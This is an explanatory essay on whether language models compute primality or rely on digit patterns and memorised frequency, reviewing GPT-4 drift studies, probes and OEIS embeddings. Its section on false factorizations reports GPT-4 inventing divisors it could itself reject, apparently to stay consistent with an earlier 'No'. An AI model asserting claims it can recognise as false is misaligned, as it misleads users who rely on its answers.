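# Do language models represent primality, or only digit patterns that go with it?

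## Three ways to get a primality question right

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Large language models, which learn to predict text from large collections of writing, often answer correctly when asked whether a number is prime. A model can arrive at the correct answer in three ways. It may rely on digit patterns, such as the fact that no prime above 5 ends in an even digit or a 5. The number may have appeared in a list of primes in the training text. Or the model may have computed, at least in part, that the number has no divisors besides 1 and itself.

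Since 2023, researchers have studied the question by prompting chat models, training small networks and measuring the internals of large models. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests for an internal representation of primality in a modern language model while controlling for the numbers' digits, size and frequency in the training text. Any answer therefore has to combine experiments that each settle part of the question.

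### Primes, remainders and the digit rule

A composite number is a whole number greater than 1 that is not prime, such as 15, which is divisible by 3 and 5. Because 15 is the product of exactly two primes, it is also called a semiprime. The residue of n modulo p, written n mod p, is the remainder when n is divided by p, so 15 mod 7 is 1. The number p divides n exactly when the residue is 0. To show by division that n is prime, it is enough to try the primes up to the square root of n, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

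The examples here are 123,457, which is prime, and 123,487, which is composite (7 × 13 × 23 × 59). They differ in a single digit, and the usual tricks for spotting a composite don't identify either one as composite.

Those tricks depend on base ten. Ten is a multiple of both 2 and 5, so every digit except the last contributes a multiple of 2 and 5, and the last digit alone determines whether either of them divides the number. Ten and all its higher powers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 123,487 add up to 25 and those of 123,457 to 22, so neither number is divisible by 3.

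When divided by 7, the powers of ten leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then the cycle repeats. The test for 123,487 multiplies its digits, from the right, by those weights and adds the results: 7×1 + 8×3 + 4×2 + 3×6 + 2×4 + 1×5 = 70, which is a multiple of 7. The same sum for 123,457 is 61, which leaves a remainder of 5. The weights for 13 are 1, 10, 9, 12, 3, 4, and they give 169 (13 × 13) for the composite number 123,487 and 139, which is not a multiple of 13, for the prime number 123,457. So digit tests for 7 and 13 exist, but they need a different multiplication at each position, and neither the last digit nor the plain digit sum is enough to determine the result. They are also less familiar. *Prime Number Determiner*, a teaching page from the University of Illinois's Office for Mathematics, Science, and Technology Education, lists a test for every number from 2 to 10 except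 7.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two divisors share a common factor, every combination of remainders occurs exactly once in any run of consecutive integers whose length is the product of the divisors. A number's remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 therefore give no information about its remainder modulo 7. The two numbers in the example pair differ by 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, so they have the same remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 but different remainders modulo 7.

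The *digit rule* combines the easy tricks. A number passes if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and its digit sum is not a multiple of 3. Every prime above 5 passes, but so do many composites, because the rule accepts 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all integers, about 27%.

### How far the digit rule gets

The rule's score depends on how common primes are. PrimePages' *How Many Primes are There?* explains that, by the prime number theorem, a random integer near n has about a 1/ln n chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If d is that chance, the share of composites that pass the rule is (4/15 − d)/(1 − d). On a test made up half of primes and half of random composites, the rule classifies every prime correctly and misclassifies only the composites that pass. Near a million, d is 7.2%, about 21% of composites pass, and the score is 90%.

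| Size of the numbers | Primes among all integers | Digit rule, half primes and half random composites | Primes among the integers that pass | Digit rule, digit-matched set | Digit rule plus division by 7, 11 and 13, digit-matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near a thousand | 14.5% | 93% | 54% | 50% | 81% |
| near a million | 7.2% | 90% | 27% | 50% | 69% |
| near a trillion | 3.6% | 88% | 14% | 50% | 66% |

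Exact counts give the same score as the estimate, 93%. Of the integers up to 1,000, 266 pass the rule: 165 primes, the number 1, and 100 of the 831 composites.

The third column is the most worrying. A system that has never divided anything by 7 scores around 90%, and would stay above 86% however large the numbers became. Yet near a trillion, six out of seven numbers that pass the rule are composite. The score is high because most of any random sample consists of easy composites, which are even numbers and multiples of 3 and 5.

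A *digit-matched set* contains equal numbers of primes and composites that are the same size, pass the digit rule and have the same last digits, such as the prime 123,457 and the composite 123,487. The rule gives every number in the set the same answer, so it scores 50%, no better than guessing.

These scores are all *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of primes and the share of composites classified correctly. Plain accuracy on random integers would be misleading, because near a trillion a system that always answered "composite" would be right 96% of the time. One widely discussed test of GPT-4 in 2023 used only primes, so a system that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

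### What each explanation predicts

Under the *digit explanation*, a model bases its answer on digit patterns that correlate with primality. It should then give the same answer for 123,457 and 123,487. Its score on random composites should fall only slightly as numbers grow, while its score on digit-matched sets should be 50% at every size. Whether a composite's smallest prime factor is 7 or 349 should make no difference.

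A model doesn't need the whole digit rule to score well, either. In *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network to sort integers below 2^32 by residue, including BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. BERT learned to tell odd from even perfectly. On residues modulo 3, it scored about 33%, no better than guessing, when given the separate digits, and 100% once the researchers added the digit sum to the input. Summing digits was evidently the hard part, at least for that network. A model that had learned only the last-digit half of the rule would still score about 82% on a test of numbers near a million, half of them primes and half random composites.

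The *memory explanation* holds that a model's answer depends on what its training text said about that particular number. A model could have seen several pages that identify 123,457 as prime. PrimePages' *123457* opens by stating that it is. The site's list of the first 10,000 primes ends too early to include it, at 104,729 (PrimePages' *104729*, 2002). But PrimePages' *Lists of small primes* also offers the first 100,008 primes, which must include 123,457 because there are only 78,498 primes below a million. The site's longest list contains fifty million primes and ends at 982,451,653 (PrimePages' *The first fifty million primes*).

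Any given model may not have been trained on these files, since developers may well filter out pages that contain only numbers. The relevant factor is *pretraining exposure*, which is how often, and in what contexts, a number occurred in the text a model learned from. If a model answers from memory, its accuracy should track exposure, and size should matter only because larger numbers appear less often. Complete lists of primes soon become too long to store as the numbers grow. Caldwell estimates in *FAQ*, a note on the same site, that a single computer might with good compression hold all the 16-digit primes, of which there are about 249 trillion, but that a complete list for 20 digits is out of reach.

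A model that relies on memory should still get some primes far beyond the lists right, because some large primes are famous, such as the *Mersenne primes*, which have the form 2^p − 1. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), a test of numerical reasoning, included 2^31 − 1 (2,147,483,647) because training data probably discuss it. The test also included two composites of the same form, 2^27 − 1 and 2^29 − 1, both of which pass the digit rule. A model that relied on memory of individual numbers could get 2^31 − 1 right but have no basis for judging an obscure ten-digit prime. It would also struggle with the composite 123,487, because people publish lists of primes far more often than lists of composites, and a number's absence from a list of primes helps only a model that has retained nearly the whole list.

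Under the *computation explanation*, the model works out divisibility and bases its answer on the result. If it does so fully, digit-matched sets should be no harder than random ones, and neither fame nor exposure should matter. However, the calculation is long. Trial division of 123,457 requires testing the 70 primes up to 351. A number near a million requires 168 primes, and one near a trillion requires 78,498. Computers use faster tests, which raise numbers to large powers and check the remainder, but these also need long chains of exact arithmetic.

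Computation can also be partial, and this case is probably the easiest to misread. Suppose a model applies the digit rule and then tries dividing only by 7, 11 and 13. Its score on digit-matched sets, shown in the last column of the table, is well above guessing but falls as numbers grow, levelling off at about 64%. Such a model would correctly reject 123,487, which is divisible by 7, but wrongly accept 123,197 (349 × 353), which also passes the digit rule. Partial computation therefore produces an error rate that depends on the composite's smallest prime factor and jumps just past the largest divisor the model tries.

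A model could use different methods for different numbers. It could recall small primes from memory, test a few divisors for mid-sized numbers, and rely on last digits for the rest. A single overall score would combine the results of all three methods.

### How a model takes in a number

What a model could compute about a number depends on how software called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, the chunks of text that the model treats as single units. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two conventions. The Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B, reports that this model's tokenizer groups digits in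 threes from the left. It therefore splits the two example numbers into 123 followed by 457, and 123 followed by 487.

A tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit blocks from the left hides the final digit, so the model has to learn from text that the token 457 stands for something ending in 7. But the blocks also allow a shortcut for six-digit numbers. Because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, subtracting one block from the other is enough to test for all three divisors. For 123,487, the difference is 487 − 123 = 364, which is a multiple of 7 and 13, so the number is too. For 123,457, the difference is 334, which is a multiple of none of the three. The shortcut fails for seven-digit numbers such as 1,234,577, which is split into 123, 457 and 7, because each block now has a different place value. A procedure that a model learned on six-digit numbers would therefore not work unchanged on seven-digit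 ones.

Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it at the model's input. Under the three-digit convention, 123,457 has no embedding of its own, only one for each of its tokens, 123 and 457. The model's layers update these vectors in sequence, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The updated vectors are called *hidden states*. Any property of 123,457 as a whole, including its primality, can appear only in hidden states at the token 457 or later. A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers and produces one token of output. Because the number of layers is fixed, a model that must answer "prime" or "composite" immediately has the same number of successive steps for a number near a trillion as for 15. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another forward pass for every token it writes, which loosens this limit considerably.

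### What a linear probe can show

Researchers usually test whether hidden states contain some property by training a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden representation. To probe for primality, researchers would feed the model several thousand numbers, record the hidden state h for each, and label each number prime or composite. They would then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for primes and negative for composites, and measure the accuracy on numbers not used in the fitting. A classifier of this form is called a *linear probe*.

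Probes can also read residues. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict n mod T from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They report *Cohen's kappa*, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%. With T equally common classes, kappa is (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), so a probe that predicts the last digit (T = 10) correctly 55% of the time has a kappa of 50%.

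A number held out from the probe's training data may still have appeared in the language model's pretraining data. The model may have seen 123,457 many times, for example, and its hidden state could carry a trace of that. A successful probe may therefore be relying on the model's memory of particular numbers, or on digit patterns. If the composites are a random sample, a probe that uses only the last digit and the digit sum will reach about 90% accuracy on numbers near a million, and it will do just as well on new numbers.

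As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, a model's later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Linear probes reduce the second problem because they can do so little on their own. However, a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the model may hold it in a form that no single weighted sum can recover.

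Experiments show that models do not always use the information a probe can read from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements, broke it down into simpler features of the model's activity, and deleted selected features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Deleting features chosen by taking into account how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, while deleting the features that lined up best with the probe's weights flipped it only about a third as often. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction in small models that process nested brackets, a task with a known correct mechanism against which researchers can compare the model.

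The reasoning from the work on truth and brackets also applies to arithmetic. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then check by intervening on the model. For primality, researchers would take the hidden state for 123,457, shift it along the direction w towards the composite side, and let the forward pass continue. If the answer changes to "composite", and equally large shifts in random directions don't change it, that is some evidence that the model's answer depends on what the probe measures.

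## A test of GPT-4 that contained only primes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that GPT-4 had lost almost all of its ability to recognise prime numbers in three months. They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same 500 numbers. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

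The paper came out in July 2023, when many users already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse, and it spread quickly. Some coverage misreported its results, including Fortune (2023), which presented the percentages as how often each model correctly identified a single number, 17,077. That number was only the paper's example. The researchers asked about 500 different numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, using the prompt "Is 17077 a prime number?" with the number changed each time. The prompt also told the model to think step by step and finish with "[Yes]" or "[No]".

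All 500 were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

### An earlier study of false factorizations

The numbers came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which examined what a model does after it gives a wrong answer. Using only primes suited that purpose because a model that wrongly denies that a number is prime usually backs up the denial with a factorization, which is always false and easy to check.

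When asked for an answer without reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong on 374 of the 500 primes and GPT-3.5 on 339. GPT-4 called 9,677 composite and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each claimed factor in a new session, such as whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected its own factors in 346 of the 374 cases, and GPT-3.5 in 125 of 339. The researchers concluded that the models could often recognise these claims as false, and had produced them to stay consistent with a "No" they had already written.

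That may well be right, but the follow-up questions were one-sided too. Because the numbers were all prime, the correct answer to essentially every one was no. GPT-4 had answered no to three quarters of the original questions, and a model that tends to say no would seem to catch its own mistakes. Including some composites with their true divisors would have shown whether GPT-4 could tell true divisors from false ones.

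Zhang and colleagues argued that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) cannot test in one forward pass whether a number above a certain size is prime, so they expected direct answers to fail. Below 20,000, trial division needs at most 34 primes, and none of the divisions depends on the result of another, so the limit may not apply to their test.

Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" cut the errors to 37 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-3.5. But because every number in the test was prime, a switch from "no" to "yes" would produce the same improvement as better arithmetic. It is suspicious that GPT-3.5 got 99.6% of the primes right with that sentence, while its March version got only 7.4% right with the wording Chen and colleagues used in the later study. The March version tended to write "[No]" before reasoning that 17,077 is prime, and the researchers scored the "[No]"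 as its answer.

The GitHub user m9e re-ran the test on 100 of the primes, with the randomness setting at zero and an added instruction describing the model as an expert mathematician. The March GPT-3.5 then got nearly all of them right, and the June GPT-4 got about 60%. Scores that change this much with the wording mostly measure which answer the prompt makes likely.

In a later study of open models, *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a model wrongly answered "No" when asked whether 10,463 is prime, and gave the factorization 103 × 101, which equals 10,403. The researchers traced the false factors to three pieces of the prompt: the digit chunks 104 and 63, and the word "prime". When they put those pieces into a different prompt, about a telephone number 12310463, the reply again wrongly gave 103 as a factor. In this case at least, the factor seems to have come from the digit chunks and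 not from division.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's composites

Before the end of July, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, added the missing composites, testing the same four model versions on 500 of them from the same range. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so neither the digit rule nor division by 7, 11 and 13 would show that it was composite. For example, 17,057 (37 × 461) would qualify, and it has the same last digit as the prime 17,077.

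The March GPT-4 almost always answered that these composites were prime, and the June version almost always answered that they were composite. The two versions of GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were about equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed. The effect of a constant answer is easy to work out:

| | 500 primes only | 500 primes and 500 composites |
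|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |

A change of default therefore looks like a collapse on the first set and makes no difference on the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers frequently adjust by further training, or fine-tuning. Kapoor speculated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March. OpenAI declined to comment on the study.

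The semiprimes also count against the memory explanation, at least for the March GPT-4's answers, because a model that relied on a remembered list of primes would have rejected semiprimes such as 17,057.

### The revised test

Chen and colleagues expanded their test within two weeks; the changelog of their data repository, *LLM Drifts*, dates the change to 1 August 2023. The revised paper, which cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding, keeps the 500 primes and adds 500 composites chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the new test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

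The revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* also breaks the answers down by type of number. The table uses that breakdown to show the share of each type that each model got right. It also includes two digit-based tests, scored on all the integers in the range.

| | Primes correct | Composites correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
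| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| Last digit only (accept 1, 3, 7 or 9) | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% |
| Full digit rule | 100% | 82.4% | 91.2% |

(The 14.8% for the March GPT-3.5 is twice the figure in the first version of the paper. The other three results on primes match.)

The revision addresses half of the criticism by including composites, so a model can no longer score well by always giving the same answer. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" to 987 of the 1,000 numbers and scored 51%. But the composites are too easy to identify. Only 2,974 of the 16,907 composites in the range pass the digit rule, so the rule alone scores 91%, seven points more than GPT-4's best score. The abstract describes the March version as "reasonable" at telling primes from composites, but its score of 84% gives no reason to think that the model tested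 divisibility by 7 or anything larger.

The March GPT-4 also scored almost the same as a test that looks only at the last digit. It accepted 29.4% of the composites as prime, against 32.6% for the last-digit test, and a sample of 500 could produce a gap of that size by chance. A model that rejects numbers ending in an even digit or a 5, and answers "prime" to nearly everything else, would reject about two thirds of random composites and accept nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's semiprimes, which would reconcile the two sets of results. If so, their description of the March model as simply guessing "prime" is a little too harsh, since it did respond to the easiest digit cue.

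The replies that Chen and colleagues print fit this reading. The March GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, which end in 0 and 5. It accepted 4,323 as prime, although 4,323 is 3 × 11 × 131. In that reply it wrote that 4323 / 3 is 1441 "with a remainder" and that 4323 / 11 is 393 "with a remainder". Both quotients are correct and neither division leaves a remainder, so either one should have led the model to reject 4,323.

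The totals match, but GPT-4 and the last-digit test may have accepted different numbers. The repository lists each question with each model's reply, so anyone can check whether the composites GPT-4 accepted were the ones ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

The two teams also disagreed about the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March GPT-4's replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with the correct conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that for 19,997 the model listed the primes it needed to try, then asserted without showing any division that none of them divides the number. In another run on the same number, it wrote out a quotient for each divisor. Writing out steps raised the score, since the March GPT-4 got only 59.6% on the balanced set when asked for an immediate answer. But a written check of the last digit would be enough to explain most of that gain.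 Later models that write out their steps need to be considered separately.

### A bias towards "composite" or towards "no"

Both Zhang's and Chen's teams asked whether a number was prime, so a model could answer "no" because it favoured "composite" or because it favoured the word "no". Evidence from other yes/no tasks makes a general lean towards "no" plausible. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias towards "No" on yes/no questions in all the models it tested. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the bias was strongest where the model lacked the knowledge to answer, and that offering the same answers as multiple-choice options reduced it.

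The June GPT-4 fits that description, because it was asked a hard yes/no question and answered "no" nearly every time. The March GPT-4 doesn't, because it tended to answer "yes" for numbers it couldn't easily reject. Asking "Is 17077 a composite number?" would help separate the two biases. A model that defaults to "composite" would answer yes, while one that defaults to "no" would answer no, which is correct because 17077 is prime. A balanced set corrects the score for either bias but doesn't show which one the model has.

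A model that always gives the same answer can also have information about primality that its answers don't show. With little randomness in the output, a model writes "No" whenever it gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes". Suppose the June GPT-4 gave "Yes" a probability of 30% for the prime 17,077 and 5% for the composite 17,057. It would answer "No" both times. But if it consistently gave "Yes" a higher probability for primes than for composites across a large digit-matched set, it would have information about primality beyond the digit rule, even with an accuracy of 50%. Zhang and colleagues could not check for this because OpenAI's interface did not give them the probabilities. Outside researchers also could not train a probe on GPT-4's hidden states, because OpenAI had not released them.

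## Primality learned from the company numbers keep

A linear probe can score 100% on primality even when the system it probes has never divided one number by another. Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, got that score from vectors trained on the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of sequences such as the primes, the Fibonacci numbers and the powers of 2. One version of the vectors had no digit information and was trained only on which integers appeared together in those sequences.

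### Integers treated as words

Ryskina and Knight treated each sequence as a sentence and each integer as a word. Their training set contained 302,281 sequences with an average of 43 integers each. They turned the integers into vectors using several methods that language researchers had developed for words.

One was an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a sequence one item at a time. It learned to predict the next integer. Each integer started with an arbitrary embedding, a list of 100 numbers. Training adjusted the embedding a little whenever the integer occurred, so integers with similar continuations ended up with similar embeddings. Ryskina and Knight then kept only the embeddings.

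Ryskina and Knight also used FastText, which learns vectors by predicting which items occur near each other. It normally uses spelling too, by averaging a vector for the whole integer with vectors for its chunks of three to six digits. They also trained a version without the chunks, so the digits shared by the prime 1,009 and the composite 1,007 (19 × 53) have no effect on their vectors. The simplest method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), counts how often each integer occurs in each sequence and compresses the table of counts into at most 65 numbers per integer.

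For comparison, they used ready-made vectors trained on English text, including GloVe, which was trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages. They fitted a linear probe to each set of vectors using the integers from 1 to 1,000, then tested it on 1,001 to 2,000. The table shows the share of correct answers for each probe and for two simple rules on the same test range.

| Vectors or rule | Divisible by 3? | Prime? |
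|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Digit sum (for 3) and full digit rule (for primes) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GloVe, English text | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| SkipGram, English text | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| FastText, English text | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| LSA, OEIS | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, OEIS | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| FastText, OEIS, with digit chunks | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| FastText, OEIS, whole integers only | 0.98 | 1.00 |

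No single component of any vector beat the constant answer on primality, so the probes that succeeded were combining many components.

### Why digits don't explain the score

The digit rule accepts 268 of the 1,000 test integers: all 135 primes and 133 composites. Its accuracy is 86.7%, nearly the same as the 86.5% from always answering "composite". Its balanced accuracy is 92%, compared with 50% for the constant answer.

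That makes the low scores hard to interpret. Vectors that carried the whole digit rule could still have scored 0.87. But the English vectors probably didn't carry it, because even on separating odd numbers from even ones they scored only 0.76, 0.52 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.50.

The high scores are much clearer. On this range, the digit rule plus division by 7, 11 and 13 would score 94%, and adding 17 would raise that to just under 96%, so the LSTM's 0.95 is about as good as trial division by the first six or seven primes. FastText's 1.00 is rounded, so it allows at most five errors. Its probe must therefore have classified as composite at least 40 of the 45 composites in the range with no prime factor below 19, such as 1,007 and 1,849 (43 × 43).

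The results for divisibility by 3 suggest that training did not lead the vectors to encode divisibility. The LSTM's vectors scored 0.95 on primality but only 0.71 on divisibility by 3, barely above the score for always giving the same answer. A system that worked out primality by division would need to get divisibility by 3 right early on. A linear probe could miss remainders stored in a more complicated form, but FastText's whole-integer version had no digits or numerical values to divide.

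The remaining explanation is co-occurrence. An integer that mostly appears alongside primes gets a vector similar to theirs. The plain list of primes can't be the direct source for the test range, because OEIS stores only about the first 180 digits of a sequence, which takes the primes to roughly 350. The evidence about 1,009 must come from other entries, such as lists of primes with some special property.

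Ryskina and Knight show the effect by averaging the vectors for 73, 97 and 83 and finding the other numbers whose vectors are closest to that average. The OEIS vectors that use digit chunks gave 79, 71, 67, 89, 77 and 103, all prime except 77. FastText's English vectors gave 82, 81, 78, 84, 76 and 79, which are just numbers of about the same size.

A newer OEIS model, described in *IntSeqBERT* (2026), would be poorly suited to repeating the test because it receives each integer's remainders modulo 2 through 101 as input. For integers from 102 to 10,608, those remainders are enough to determine whether the number is prime, since every composite in that range has a prime factor no larger than 101.

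### How often a number appears

Just counting how often an integer occurs in OEIS gives a lot of information about whether it is prime. *Sloane's Gap* (Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil, 2011) studied these counts for integers up to 10,000. They fall steeply as the integers get larger, but form two bands with a visible gap between them. The researchers placed the boundary mostly by comparing each integer with its neighbours, within 100 on either side for smaller integers and 350 for larger ones. About 18% of integers were above the boundary.

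Between 301 and 10,000, all but three of the 1,167 primes were above the gap, and 92.9% of the other numbers were below it. As a test for primes, the gap has a balanced accuracy of 96%, compared with 92% for the digit rule on the same range.

The composites above the gap included most squares and many numbers with unusually many factors. A number's fame also affects its count. Mathematicians know the composite 1,729 (7 × 13 × 19) as the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. In February 2009, it occurred 380 times, while its neighbour 1,730 occurred only 106 times. A cutoff based on counts would probably classify 1,729 as prime, and so would the digit rule.

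Ryskina and Knight don't report how well counts alone would do on their test, so some of their probe's success may come from how often each number appears rather than from its particular neighbours. But frequency can't explain everything that number vectors contain, since Fu and colleagues found that remainder probes fell to chance when the training text kept each number's frequency but not its context. LSA also failed on primality even though it started from a table of counts, perhaps because the patterns of small, common integers dominated its compressed vectors.

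### Two meanings of "held out"

Testing on 1,001 to 2,000 ensured that the probe had never received the label for 1,009. The vector for 1,009 could still contain information about that label, because every training sequence containing 1,009 had helped to shape the vector, including any that listed only primes.

The test integers were therefore held out from the probe's training but not from pretraining. The result shows that the probe generalised to new vectors, but not that the vectors contained a method for judging whether integers absent from pretraining are prime.

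Their OEIS vectors could not have passed a test on unseen integers, because all integers that occurred fewer than three times in training shared one placeholder vector. A classifier using these vectors would therefore have given the same answer for a rare prime and a rare composite. This affects most of the integers in the database. The training set contained about 1.5 million different integers, and 83% of them occurred only once.

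A language model that splits numbers into digit tokens can process a number that never appeared in its training text, so researchers can in principle hold numbers out of pretraining. They need access to the training text to check that those numbers are absent.

### A prime classifier built from web counts

Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2007), in *The Google Similarity Distance*, had already classified small numbers as prime or composite using only counts of web pages. Suppose the more common of two search terms appears on A pages, the rarer one on B pages, and both together on C pages. Cilibrasi and Vitányi define the distance between the terms as

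log(A/C) / log(N/B),

where N is roughly the number of pages the search engine covers. Terms that often share pages are close together. At the time, for example, the distance between "horse" and "rider" was 0.443.

*Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which a standard classifier was trained to tell primes from composites by each number's distance to five anchor words: "composite", "number", "orange", "prime" and "record". The training set had 21 primes and 22 composites. On 19 other numbers, the classifier reportedly got 18 right and mistook 110 for a prime.

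The score was too high by one because the table listed 91, which is 7 × 13, as a prime. *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009), a later account of the method, counts 91 as an error and gives the score as 17 out of 19.

The digit rule also gets 17 of these 19 numbers right, but it wrongly accepts 49 and 91, while the web classifier wrongly accepted 91 and 110. No test based on the last digit would accept 110, so the classifier was evidently using something else. Size may have been a factor. All eight primes in the test were 79 or larger, and 91 and 110 were the only composites above 49, so calling every number above 49 prime would produce the same answers. The classifier is unlikely to have learned that exact cutoff, because its training set included many primes below 49, but 19 numbers are too few to rule out some mixture of size and association with the word "prime".

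The method was also limited to numbers below about 200 because, as *Compression-based Similarity* (2011) explains, larger ones may not occur on enough web pages. The classifier uses only what people have written about each number, so this is the memory explanation in its plainest form.

### Frequency and arithmetic in language models

The OEIS and web experiments show that memory could be enough to recognise many primes. They don't establish whether language models depend on exposure in this way, and most of the evidence on that comes from arithmetic and factual questions.

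Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training text is public. They counted how often numbers occurred in that text and asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth, though even the rarer numbers had occurred millions of times. On addition, where it scored 88.2%, the gap was 16.8 points.

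GPT-J did almost equally well on common and rare numbers when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, it got 99.6% right and frequency made no difference. Accuracy that high leaves little room for a gap, but the result is consistent with a simple digit procedure being enough for the task. A model that relied on the digit rule for primality should likewise do about equally well on common and rare numbers of the same size.

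Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and that confounders may remain. The obvious one is size, because frequent numbers also tend to be small. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents and found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to n^−0.77. A number ten times as large therefore appears about one-sixth as often, and it is usually harder to multiply. Size can't explain why GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, but 24, unlike 23, is also even and has many small factors.

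The problem is worse for primality, because a model that partly computes it would also be less accurate on larger numbers. A drop in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that the model relies on memory.

Two recent studies of mathematical tasks run into the same overlap:

- *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) measures the burden of large numbers in word problems by adding up their logarithms. The measure deliberately combines the difficulty of handling more digits with the expected rarity of larger numbers, so it can't say which of them matters.
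- *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searches a model family's public post-training data for the exact sums used in its tests. It finds 76 of 98 two-digit sums, one of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. The search doesn't cover pretraining data. The study also compares each sum with equivalent ones that have the same result and the same pattern of carries, as 47 + 38 and 48 + 37 do, which keeps difficulty nearly constant while changing the exact wording the model may have seen.

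### Changing the training text

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled their models' training data to separate how often a name appears from whether it is the correct answer. The models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so choosing the more frequently mentioned country often gives the right answer.

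The researchers trained small models from scratch and saved them at intervals. For each saved version, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often it had seen each country, the order of the names in the question, and the countries' true areas. Early in training, frequency was the best predictor. Later the models favoured a position in the question. They finally favoured the correct answer when worked comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, but never learned the task at 0.01%.

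When the researchers evened out how often the countries appeared, the models relied much less on frequency early in training and learned the correct comparison sooner. This is the causal evidence that Razeghi and colleagues lacked. The open OLMo-2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, went through the same phases in the same order, although not every model went through every phase on every task. Some of the bias lasted in the small models, which were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more frequent name. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on primes.

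Frequency can affect a model's answers even if the model is not reciting its training text. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that translation scores rose with the number of relevant phrases in the training data, and that larger models produced more phrase pairs absent from that data. More exposure seems to have helped those models generalise. The study found that memorisation played a greater role in factual questions, and "Is 123,457 prime?" could be like either translation or a factual question.

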